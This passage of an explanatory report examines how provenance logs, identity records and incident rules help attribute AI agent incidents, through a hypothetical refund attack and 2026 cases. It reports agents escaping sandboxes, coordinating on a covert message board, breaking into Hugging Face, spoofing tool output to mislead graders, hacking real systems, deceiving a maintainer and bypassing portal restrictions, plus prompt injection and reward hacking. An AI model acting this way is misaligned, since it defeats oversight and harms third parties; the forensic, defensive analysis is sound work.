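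A trace in this format may also lack the text that the model read. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event that records the chat history and settings, but operators have to opt in, and some programming languages didn't yet support such events in May 2026. Shah and Kathrotia found that the conventions have no fields for how far a source is trusted, where a memory came from or what a summary left out. In their test, traces in this format led to the correct step in only 10.8% of faulty runs, though the same doubts about the choice of faults apply here.

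| Format | What it can express about sources | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Which data a step used, and who was responsible for the data | Whether the data changed the result or had authority to | Established general standard |
| *PROV-AGENT* | The same, with specific records for prompts, responses and tool use | Protection against later changes | Research extension of PROV |
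| OpenTelemetry | The order of model and tool calls, and the chat history if the operator opts in | Source trust, origins of memories, losses in summaries | In development |

An operator can have the harness attach the missing fields to ordinary OpenTelemetry spans without waiting for a better standard. But unless companies agree on names for those fields, an investigator would have to translate one company's names into another's.

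### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

The records are small. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes each, so a run with a thousand records needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte. Most kinds of record took around 20 microseconds or less to write. Checking whether a summary has kept the user's instructions takes longer because it requires another model call.

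The full text takes more space, especially if the harness saves every prompt separately. Suppose each of 200 model calls adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt. Saving every prompt in full would store 20.1 million tokens, all but 200,000 of them repeats. The harness can instead store each piece of text once and record which pieces each prompt contained and in what order. Screenshots are harder to compress this way, and an agent that works by looking at a screen can produce hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes of them in a thousand steps.

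Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle than storage. The shop's traces would contain customers' names, addresses and bank details, and a leak could do more harm than the refund. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand needs only three keys. The time and tool name of every event remain readable, so the auditor can notice a relevant event that the operator hasn't disclosed. But if the operator refuses to hand over a key or has lost the encrypted text, the auditor can't recover the event's content from the published hash.

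Developers and operators also have trade secrets to protect, including details of the model and, for many operators, the system prompt. If the log holds a hash of the system prompt, the shop could show the prompt to an independent examiner, who would check it against the hash and report whether it allowed the refund, without publishing the wording. Wang and colleagues warn that disclosing less can remove the material that someone needs to check.

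Data protection law may require the shop to delete a customer's data while the log still matters as evidence. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content, keeps the hashes, and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid, and the shop could still prove that its policy check had allowed the call, but nobody could rerun the prompt from that record. If the shop had kept a separate hash of each source text, as Shah and Kathrotia recommend, an investigator could get version 8 of the article from the help centre, hash it, and confirm that the agent had received that text.

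## What do incident rules require the records to show, and does origin decide responsibility?

In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance on incidents in which AI agents act without instructions. Under its central definition, how the shop's refund is classified could depend on who wrote the text that prompted it, so an investigator would need to know where the instruction came from.

### What counts as a control incident

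NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to the news site MeriTalk.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies count an action as instructed if it results from an attacker's prompt injection or from a backdoor,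 a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model. They therefore don't treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident.

Another footnote distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its data is the target. One event can be both, for instance if an agent breaks into another company's system on its own initiative. The footnote's other examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

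The action can be identical in every case. Suppose the shop's agent sends $180 to a stranger's account, although the shop allows refunds only to accounts that the customer supplied or that are in the customer's file. Suppose also that the loss is big enough to be "significant". The table applies the definition literally.

| What led to the refund | Did the operator or an adversary direct it? | Control incident? |
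|---|---|---|
| An outsider planted the sentence in the help article | Yes, an adversary | No |
| Someone built a backdoor into the model | Yes, an adversary | No |
| An employee pasted the sentence into the article by mistake | Perhaps, because the operator's own staff wrote it | Unclear |
| A courier's web page told the courier's own staff to use that account, and the agent obeyed it | No | Yes |
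| A bug in the harness swapped two account numbers | No | Possibly, because the agencies count the software around the model as part of the agent system |
| The model picked the account without any text telling it to | No | Yes |

The payment service's record would be the same in all six cases. A source label would distinguish the planted sentence from the courier's page, but not the outsider from the careless employee. The definition also depends on whether the source was adversarial, and so on the author's intentions, which even the help centre's edit history might not show.

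The last row is the hardest to establish, because the investigator has to rule out every text the model read. Backdoors are even harder to rule out, since they are in the weights and leave nothing in the prompt except perhaps an odd-looking trigger, so an investigator could easily mistake a backdoored model for one that had acted on its own.

The definitions don't say who the "operator" is, and they don't mention users. In a training run or an evaluation, the operator is presumably the organisation running it. In a deployed product, it could be the shop, the company that hosts the model or even the customer. If an honest customer asks for a $240 refund and the agent pays it without the approval that the shop requires, the payment is instructed if the customer counts as an operator. If only the shop does, the payment is uninstructed, because neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

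One run can also contain both kinds of action. Suppose the planted sentence requests the refund, and the payment tool rejects the account because it isn't in the customer's file. The agent then edits the file and tries again. The attacker directed the refund, but nobody told the agent to edit the file. The footnote rules out an instructed action only as the *primary* cause of a control incident, so it seems that an incident that began with an attack could still qualify. The investigator would need provenance for each action, because one label for the whole run wouldn't show which actions the attacker directed.

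### Why the agencies separate attacks from malfunctions

In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the cloud-security company Mitiga criticises the definition for excluding prompt injection. He calls it a blind spot for companies that agents might harm, since a company loses the same money or data whether or not an attacker directed the agent.

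At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories of incident. One covers attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, and the other misuse and malfunction, including models that exploit flaws in how their goals were specified. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a similar division for its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

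Companies had also asked for new definitions. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of comments sent to NIST. The usual definition of a cybersecurity incident requires a security breach or a broken rule, but an agent can do damage using only permissions its operator gave it.

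The separation has a practical purpose, but an organisation has to establish where an action originated before it knows which guidance to follow. In the first hours after an incident, it may have to follow both sets of guidance.

### The evidence to keep

The fifth practice covers evidence. The table lists what the practice asks organisations to keep, as summarised by the National Law Review, and adds how an investigator could use each item.

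| Evidence | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Model weights and intermediate training checkpoints | Rerunning the same model, or checking when a behaviour appeared in training |
| The environments in which the agent ran | Rebuilding the tools and data that it had |
| Sandbox and network logs | Comparing the agent's own record with what left its machine |
| Rejected actions and tool calls | Explaining a workaround that followed a refusal |
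| Tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs of the agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning | Reconstructing the run |

The first four items need to be kept only as far as the investigation requires. The logs have to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. A complete reconstruction would probably include the help article, since a tool call returned it.

But the list doesn't include source labels. An organisation could keep everything in the table and still have to work out afterwards which text led to an action, with the error rates that involves. The omission is odd because the agencies' own definition depends on which text led to the action.

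It would also help indirectly if people verified key facts and models from a different family cross-checked them, because a model from the same family might repeat the original model's mistake. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). People would have much less to read when checking a few key facts after an incident.

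Before restarting an agent, the organisation should also confirm that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the run. The stored prompts and tool responses needed for that replay would also let an investigator rerun the agent without the help article and see whether the incident still happens.

The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that they are particularly for agents that developers haven't yet released, including agents with reduced safeguards. A shop that uses a customer-support agent is therefore well outside their main audience.

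The National Law Review nevertheless expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its agents reasonably. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and requests for evidence in lawsuits. If that happens, the shop's insurer might ask whether the refund was a control incident, and the shop would need provenance records to answer.

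### Guidance for deployed agents

NIST also published a report on the May workshop, Internal Report (IR) 8621. It collects the views of the more than 400 people who attended, so it is evidence of what practitioners find difficult, not a test of any method. ExecutiveGov describes two findings that matter for attribution. AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, and the usual monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.

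Repeated reruns can compensate for the variation, but only if someone has kept the original model and prompt. Because model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each hold some of the records, workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to keep evidence. The shop could, for example, require its model provider to keep an old model version available for a fixed time.

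Participants recommended filling the gaps in monitoring by recording activity in what they called the reasoning layer. They also saw a conflict between keeping prompts for investigators and protecting the sensitive data those prompts contain. MeriTalk reports that NIST may extend its log-management guidance, SP 800-92, to cover provenance and forensic evidence. NIST has set no deadline, so operators don't know when they might get a government standard for source labels.

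Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has also concluded that existing incident frameworks don't adequately deal with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident extends may shut down much more than it needs to. The shop, for example, might take its whole support agent offline when removing one article would have stopped the immediate attack.

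In May 2026, CISA (2026) and its partners in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance for organisations that use agents. It is closer to the shop's situation than the October practices. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the guidance's five groups of risks: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The main recommendations include limiting what agents can access, managing their identities, monitoring them continuously and making someone explicitly accountable for them. These measures would make a bad refund less likely and show who was in charge of the agent, but they don't specifically include recording which text led to an action.

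### The EU AI Act

Unlike the American guidance, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding. Four of its articles cover logs and incidents, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in regulated products such as machinery. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In the refund case, the shop would be the deployer.

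| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents, starting with the provider |
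| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

None of the four requires source labels. Article 12 comes closest. It requires systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, to log the database searched and the input that produced a match. For other high-risk systems, it describes the purposes of the logs but doesn't list fields. A regulator might decide that identifying an agent's risks requires a log of where its instructions came from, but Article 12 doesn't include that requirement.

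Article 73 requires the provider to report once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The link is to the system as a whole, so the provider can report before anyone knows whether the fault was in the model, the system prompt or a retrieved document. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, such changes could presumably include rewriting the system prompt.

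These duties have little practical force yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably won't matter much before those dates either.

The shop's agent would probably never be covered. Answering questions about parcels isn't a listed use, and the loss of $180 isn't a serious incident, which the Act limits to outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Even for a covered system, six months may be shorter than the time the agent keeps its memories.

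### Identity logs or the model's context?

Security specialists disagree about which records should come first, and some begin with identity. An agent acts through credentials, such as a service account or an API key (a code that identifies one program to another), and the system that accepts a request can log which credential the agent used. The TechRadar piece points out that the agent doesn't write these logs. It criticises the October practices for asking organisations to monitor the model, harness, host and network without mentioning identity. Mitiga stands to gain if companies invest in this kind of monitoring.

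Saul (2026), who runs the incident-response team for Amazon Web Services customers, also puts agents' identities first in his advice on preparing for incidents. He puts data flows second, including the sources a model retrieves documents from, so he doesn't claim identity logs are enough. Amazon sells the cloud services that many of these identities belong to.

Others want to record the model's input. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) argues that ordinary logs can't show what the model received, why it chose a tool or whose authority it acted under. It recommends capturing this in the harness, which handles every prompt before it reaches the model and every tool call before it runs. An operator that relies on its model provider's copy may have little time to retrieve it, since OpenAI's standard retention period for API data is 30 days, and some customers'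 terms reduce it to zero. At the NIST workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity argued for a "reproducibility envelope". Zenity has a commercial interest, as does Darinor, which offers assessments and tools.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner, because an agent that shares a service account is hard to tell apart from others using it. It also recommends provenance records that show when the agent retrieved each input and whether the input entered its memory.

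In the refund case, the payment service's log would show that the support agent's credential was used to request $180 for a certain account and that it had permission. The investigator could search for other payments made with the same credential. If a thief had stolen the agent's API key and requested the refund directly, the request would appear in the payment log but not in the harness's log, and an investigator with only the model's context would never find it.

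But the identity log can't distinguish between the six causes in the earlier table, since the agent would use the same credential and permission in every case. The context record is therefore essential for deciding which layer an action came from, and identity logs serve mainly to confirm that the agent acted. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted better records of both identity and context.

Legal Reader's *Before a Legal AI Agent Files Anything, Require an Action Receipt*, an opinion piece for lawyers, suggests a way to join them. The system that accepts an action would issue a receipt naming the agent, the person who authorised it, the permission it used and the result, with a tamper-evident reference to the source documents. This would work well for payments, but the payment service could include a reference to the help article only if the shop's harness reported it.

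### One origin or several contributing factors?

The October practices refer to a "primary cause". According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, responders should find the root cause of an incident under these practices, as well as fix the weakness the agent used. Both terms suggest that an investigation should identify a single cause.

Aviation investigators usually give several causes for an accident. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in which a sensor sent wrong data to a flawed flight-control system. The data and the software made each other more dangerous, much as a planted sentence is harmless to an agent that can't send money. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 report on the first crash, including the software's reliance on a single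 sensor, a miscalibrated replacement sensor and missing entries in the maintenance log.

Accident boards can list factors so freely partly because they don't decide who pays. Under Annex 13, the international rules for aviation investigations, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law also bars using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about cause in civil suits for damages. The US has no equivalent board for AI yet. ExecutiveGov reports that Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a five-member board, without regulatory powers, that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI.

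Responders still need to look for the origin because they have to know whether an attacker is active, and the October definition requires them to decide whether an adversary directed the action. A long list of contributing factors can also make a deliberate crime look like one oversight among many. But an operator that looks only for the origin will delete the planted sentence and leave the agent vulnerable to others like it.

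Four parties contributed to the refund, and each could have prevented the loss in a different way.

| Party | What might have prevented the loss | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the planted sentence | Not planting it | The help centre's edit history and login records |
| Operator (the shop) | Allowing refunds only to accounts in the customer's file | Tool permissions and versions of the system prompt |
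| Builder of the harness | Checking the source of the account number before the call | The harness version and its record of policy checks |
| Developer of the model | Training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text | Reruns with the same model, and comparisons with others |

The evidence is strongest for the first three. An investigator can confirm from the records that a check was missing or that the agent had permission to pay any account. It is harder to establish whether better training would have stopped this refund, since nobody can retrain the model to find out.

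The but-for test can identify all four as causes, just as reruns could show that the planted sentence and the refund clause were both necessary, but it doesn't rank them. The author meant to steal the money, while the other three at most failed to take a precaution. How much each should pay depends on what they knew, what they had promised and what precautions were reasonable.

If the contract for the harness promised that retrieved text could never supply an account number, the shop would have a strong claim against the supplier. The claim would be weak if the supplier had instead provided a check for this and warned customers to turn it on, but the shop had left it off. The provenance record would be the same in both cases, labelling the account number as coming from the help article.

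## What would provenance records have settled in recent incidents?

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into a web address that the employee's browser contacted automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

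In an attack like EchoLeak, an investigator could quickly find the malicious email from a label that recorded its sender, because the email comes from outside the company and most of the other text doesn't. The label wouldn't settle who was responsible, since Microsoft registered EchoLeak as a vulnerability in its own product. The case is also an easy test, because the researchers wrote the email and knew in advance that it was the source. In the main incidents of 2026, no outsider seems to have planted anything.

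### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack on a practice target. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through a shared server for installing software packages. They then found exposed login credentials online and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

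METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, describes how the agents organised the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, where they wrote messages as folder names on the package server. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

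Investigators identified the agents as OpenAI's without reading any prompts. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating an alert about its own network on 19 July and found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. This supports the specialists who want identity logs first. Inside OpenAI, such logs would have been less useful for telling agents apart, because many of the test environments shared one credential for the package server until early July.

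OpenAI had kept far more than identity logs. The METR team received 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the team estimated the times and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. It also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

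Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and METR's team had six days, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR reports that these agents made several mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and it can't rule out that they gave a misleading picture. If OpenAI's harness had recorded which messages each agent read before each action, the team could have computed many of the links it had to ask a model to infer.

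### Messages from other agents

When an agent read the message board, the package server returned the text, so an ordinary harness would label it "tool output, package server". That label correctly identifies the channel but doesn't show that another agent wrote the message, or what that agent had read. On 10 July, for instance, one agent found 14 exposed credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. If a second agent then used one, the credential's label would identify the package server but not the first agent or the dataset.

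The messages carried names that the agents had chosen for themselves, but anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys. METR counted at least 19 agents that posted public keys and 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key wrote the message, but not which run held the key or what that agent had read. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

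The METR team could eventually trace almost any message to its author, because OpenAI had run all the agents and kept their transcripts. If the agents had belonged to several companies, the team would have needed transcripts from each one.

A harness could restore much of this missing provenance. It can store a hash of any text an agent writes to a shared service, along with the identity of the run. If the same text later appears in another agent's tool result, the harness can link that result to the run that wrote the text. Some links would still be missing because the agents also passed files through outside services.

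A separate record of each link, showing who read what and when, would help an investigator more than carrying the writer's labels over to the reader. The agents often read long lists of messages at once, so under the cautious rule nearly every agent's label would soon have included nearly every other agent.

Such links can also show why something didn't happen. One agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. A log of completed actions would not show this exchange.

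### Did the messages direct the attack?

OpenAI's prompts told the agents to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. So the operator hadn't directed the attack, but other agents had handed out assignments. To find out how much these assignments mattered, the METR team had its analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several reasons per agent.

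| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the software that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting its practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

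These figures are rough, because the team had no time to check the classifications in detail and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Labels could have made one row firmer by showing exactly how many of the 100 agents had read an assignment before they joined, though not how many would have stayed out without it.

The agents' most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. They had already worked out the test's answers, but they had drawn on the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They hoped to learn how the software worked by breaking into Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check. An investigator searching for instructions would have passed over the paper because it contained no instruction to attack anyone. A provenance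 label would at least have kept the paper on the list of influences.

The assignments trace back to a few coordinating agents. The trail from one of the most active of them leads to the agent that founded the board, which did so without being assigned to, because it was stuck on an impossible task. Deleting its first message might have changed little, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier.

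When agents that haven't read each other's messages do the same thing, the cause is probably something they have in common. Most of these agents had the same weights, but they also shared a package server, a style of prompt and a set of tasks that included impossible ones. Under the October definition, even what the agents with assignments did would probably count as uninstructed action, because their assignments came from another OpenAI agent, which is neither the operator nor obviously an adversary.

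### A tool result that no tool produced

Some agents treated the scoring software as a threat and tampered with their own transcripts in response. They escaped from the inner part of the sandbox and replaced the component that executed tool calls, so an agent could appear to run one command while running another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

METR found clear signs of agents spoofing tool output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed. All looked like small experiments, and the preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts. But a harness would have labelled the text "SPOOFTEST" as tool output when the agent had written it. Harness records are normally the most reliable kind of provenance record, but this one failed because the agent had access to part of the recording system.

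OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI means logs other than those transcripts or has a narrower idea of what counts as an effect.

### Models that were told the target was a simulation

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found the three incidents in six of them.

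Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. TechRadar reports that Anthropic mainly blamed the harness and its own operations.

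A source label would have correctly marked the sentence about the simulation as part of the prompt, but it would not have shown that the sentence was false. An investigator could discover that only by comparing the prompt with the network settings. A finer label recording whether Anthropic or Irregular wrote the sentence might have helped to settle which company had misunderstood the arrangement.

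It's also unclear whether anyone directed these actions. The operator had told the models to attack, but only practice targets. To test how much the false sentence mattered, an investigator could replace it with a true one, such as a warning that the internet connection is live, and rerun the agents against simulated outside systems.

One of the real runs came close to such a test. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* quotes Anthropic's account of a model that assumed its target was simulated. Later in the run, the model noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. This suggests that the false belief helped cause the attack. But this is a single run, and the model might still have started the attack if the prompt had been accurate.

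A legal commentary on Mondaq compares these two cases with a third, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given an agent internet access. The agent created false identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and later edited its own public posts to make them look harmless. The institute can't say when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Labels wouldn't settle that either, but they could help with the edited posts. If another agent had read one of those posts, the label "web page" wouldn't have identified its author, but a stored hash of the original post would have revealed both the author and the change.

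### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case has the thinnest public record. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines met access restrictions on an Australian government portal. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent got around them and opened files that were not public. Services Australia, the agency affected, received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later. TechRadar notes that many organisations keep relevant logs for only 90 days, so the agency may have had less than a week to save its evidence.

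Neither publication reports which layer OpenAI blamed, and several are possible. A web page might have told the agent how to reach the files, or instructed it to do so. The person who set the task might have asked for complete figures, and the agent might have taken this as permission. The agent might have looked for another route because the portal refused it, as when the shop's agent splits a rejected $240 refund into two payments. Or the model might have picked up a habit of getting past obstacles in training.

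The portal's logs could show which files the agent opened and in what order, but they couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Source labels could probably confirm or exclude the first one, if they covered every page the agent had read. They could also show that the refusal was in the prompt when the agent chose its next step. They would help much less in deciding between the request and the habit, since the request would be present either way.

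### What is left when no source directed the action

If an investigator checks every labelled text in records that seem complete and finds nothing that directed the action, that doesn't show that the model's weights were to blame. Every action a model takes passes through its weights, including the ones an attacker plans. To blame the weights in a useful sense, the investigator has to show that this model had a tendency that a reasonable alternative would have lacked.

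The records might lack a label. In the Hugging Face case, the agents used several channels besides the main board, and resets erased parts of the transcripts. The effect of such gaps depends on how often they occur. In an invented example, an investigator starts with a 60% probability that some text directed the action, 20% that the main cause was a vague or impossible task, and 20% that it was a trained tendency. The table gives the probabilities after a search that finds no directing text.

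| Explanation | Before the search | After, if records miss 5% of directing texts | After, if records miss 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text directed the action | 60% | 7% | 31% |
| A vague or impossible task | 20% | 47% | 34% |
| A trained tendency | 20% | 47% | 34% |

With good records, the investigator can nearly dismiss the first explanation, because it would have left a label. The other two would not have left one, so their likelihood relative to each other stays the same however good the records are.

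The tasks themselves were an important factor in the OpenAI incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A provenance label can record that a task came from the benchmark, but not whether it could be solved.

The harness also affected the agents' behavior, partly because of what it left out. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and agents with more room were more likely to use the board. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's Codex product could cut that rate to less than 1% of its earlier level.

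If that result holds, the formula for the probability of necessity gives a lower limit of

(1 − 0.01) ÷ 1 = 0.99

for the research set-up, compared with the product set-up. In other words, nearly all such break-ins needed the bare harness and prompt as well as the model. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate them, and OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested. It does show how an investigator could eliminate every text in a prompt and still miss a cause in the prompt, because the missing safeguard was a text that nobody had written.

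Even rare behavior is likely to occur by chance over enough runs. If a model has a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing something in any one run, there is a 63% chance that it will happen at least once in 20,000 runs. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about 1 in 23,500, but the investigator also needs to know how many of those runs gave the model the opportunity. If only a few dozen had a live connection and a real system within easy reach, the behavior would be common among the runs where it was possible.

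### Evidence from training

Weights can also hide the earlier source of a tendency, much as the stored memories hid an earlier source in the attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI's agents had used the package server as a message board since May, during training. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which erased those messages. Two days later, agents built a new board, running on a model that had been in training while the old board existed. No label on a July prompt could reveal that connection to the old board.

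Training can strengthen such behaviour by rewarding it. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, which offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had unrestricted privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. The task counted as a success, so training made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent earned a reward by copying the hidden program it was supposed to recreate.

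OpenAI then used its models' recorded reasoning to look for similar conduct in past training. In one of the runs that contributed to the main model, agents probed their infrastructure beyond the limits of their tasks more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

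This is much better evidence that the behaviour came from the weights than a search for labels that found none. It's also somewhat more credible because it reflects badly on the company that published it. But the behaviour could have become more common for other reasons, such as the model becoming more capable and finding more opportunities. OpenAI designed the search after the incident, when it knew what to look for. METR's team didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope, so nobody independent has confirmed this part. The table lists what a stronger case would need.

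| Evidence | What it would establish | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes that rewarded similar conduct | Training could have taught the tendency | OpenAI describes several |
| Saved versions of the model from different stages, all given the same test | When the tendency appeared, and how strong it was | OpenAI reports rates during training, which may also reflect changes in the tasks |
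| A second model trained without those rewards | Whether the rewards caused the tendency | Not reported |
| Other models in the same harness, with the same prompts | Whether the tendency is particular to this model | GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, but a fair comparison also needs the total number of agents that OpenAI launched on each model |
| Reruns of the model with the message board removed | How far the weights would have led to the attack without other agents | METR couldn't query the main model |

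The third row is the most informative and the most expensive. A developer might have to repeat weeks of training for one comparison, so it would probably have to use a smaller model instead. The fifth row is cheaper and still possible, because OpenAI says it has moved the model's saved versions to restricted storage. OpenAI has good security reasons for the restriction, but the restriction also makes outside investigators depend on the company for the evidence that could be most damaging to it.

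An investigator who traced the action past the weights to the rewards given in training would find an origin in how the developer ran that training. People chose the training tasks, left faults in some of them and let the rewards stand. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks but can't guarantee that every problem has a proper solution at this scale. A company can change how it runs training, and others can hold it responsible for how it does so.

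OpenAI places the cause in more than one layer. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a persistent model and messages from other agents, and it also faults the security of its test environment. One agent gave a similar explanation in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### How much companies disclose

OpenAI's report is unusually detailed. The security company Manifold has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports the main results.

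| Finding | Share or time |
|---|---|
| Incidents with a fully disclosed root cause | 24%, or about 14 of 59 |
| Incidents with the exact model and version disclosed | 12%, or about 7 of 59 |
| Core details of the agents' set-up that companies did not fully reveal | 92% |
| Median time from the first action to disclosure | 70 days |

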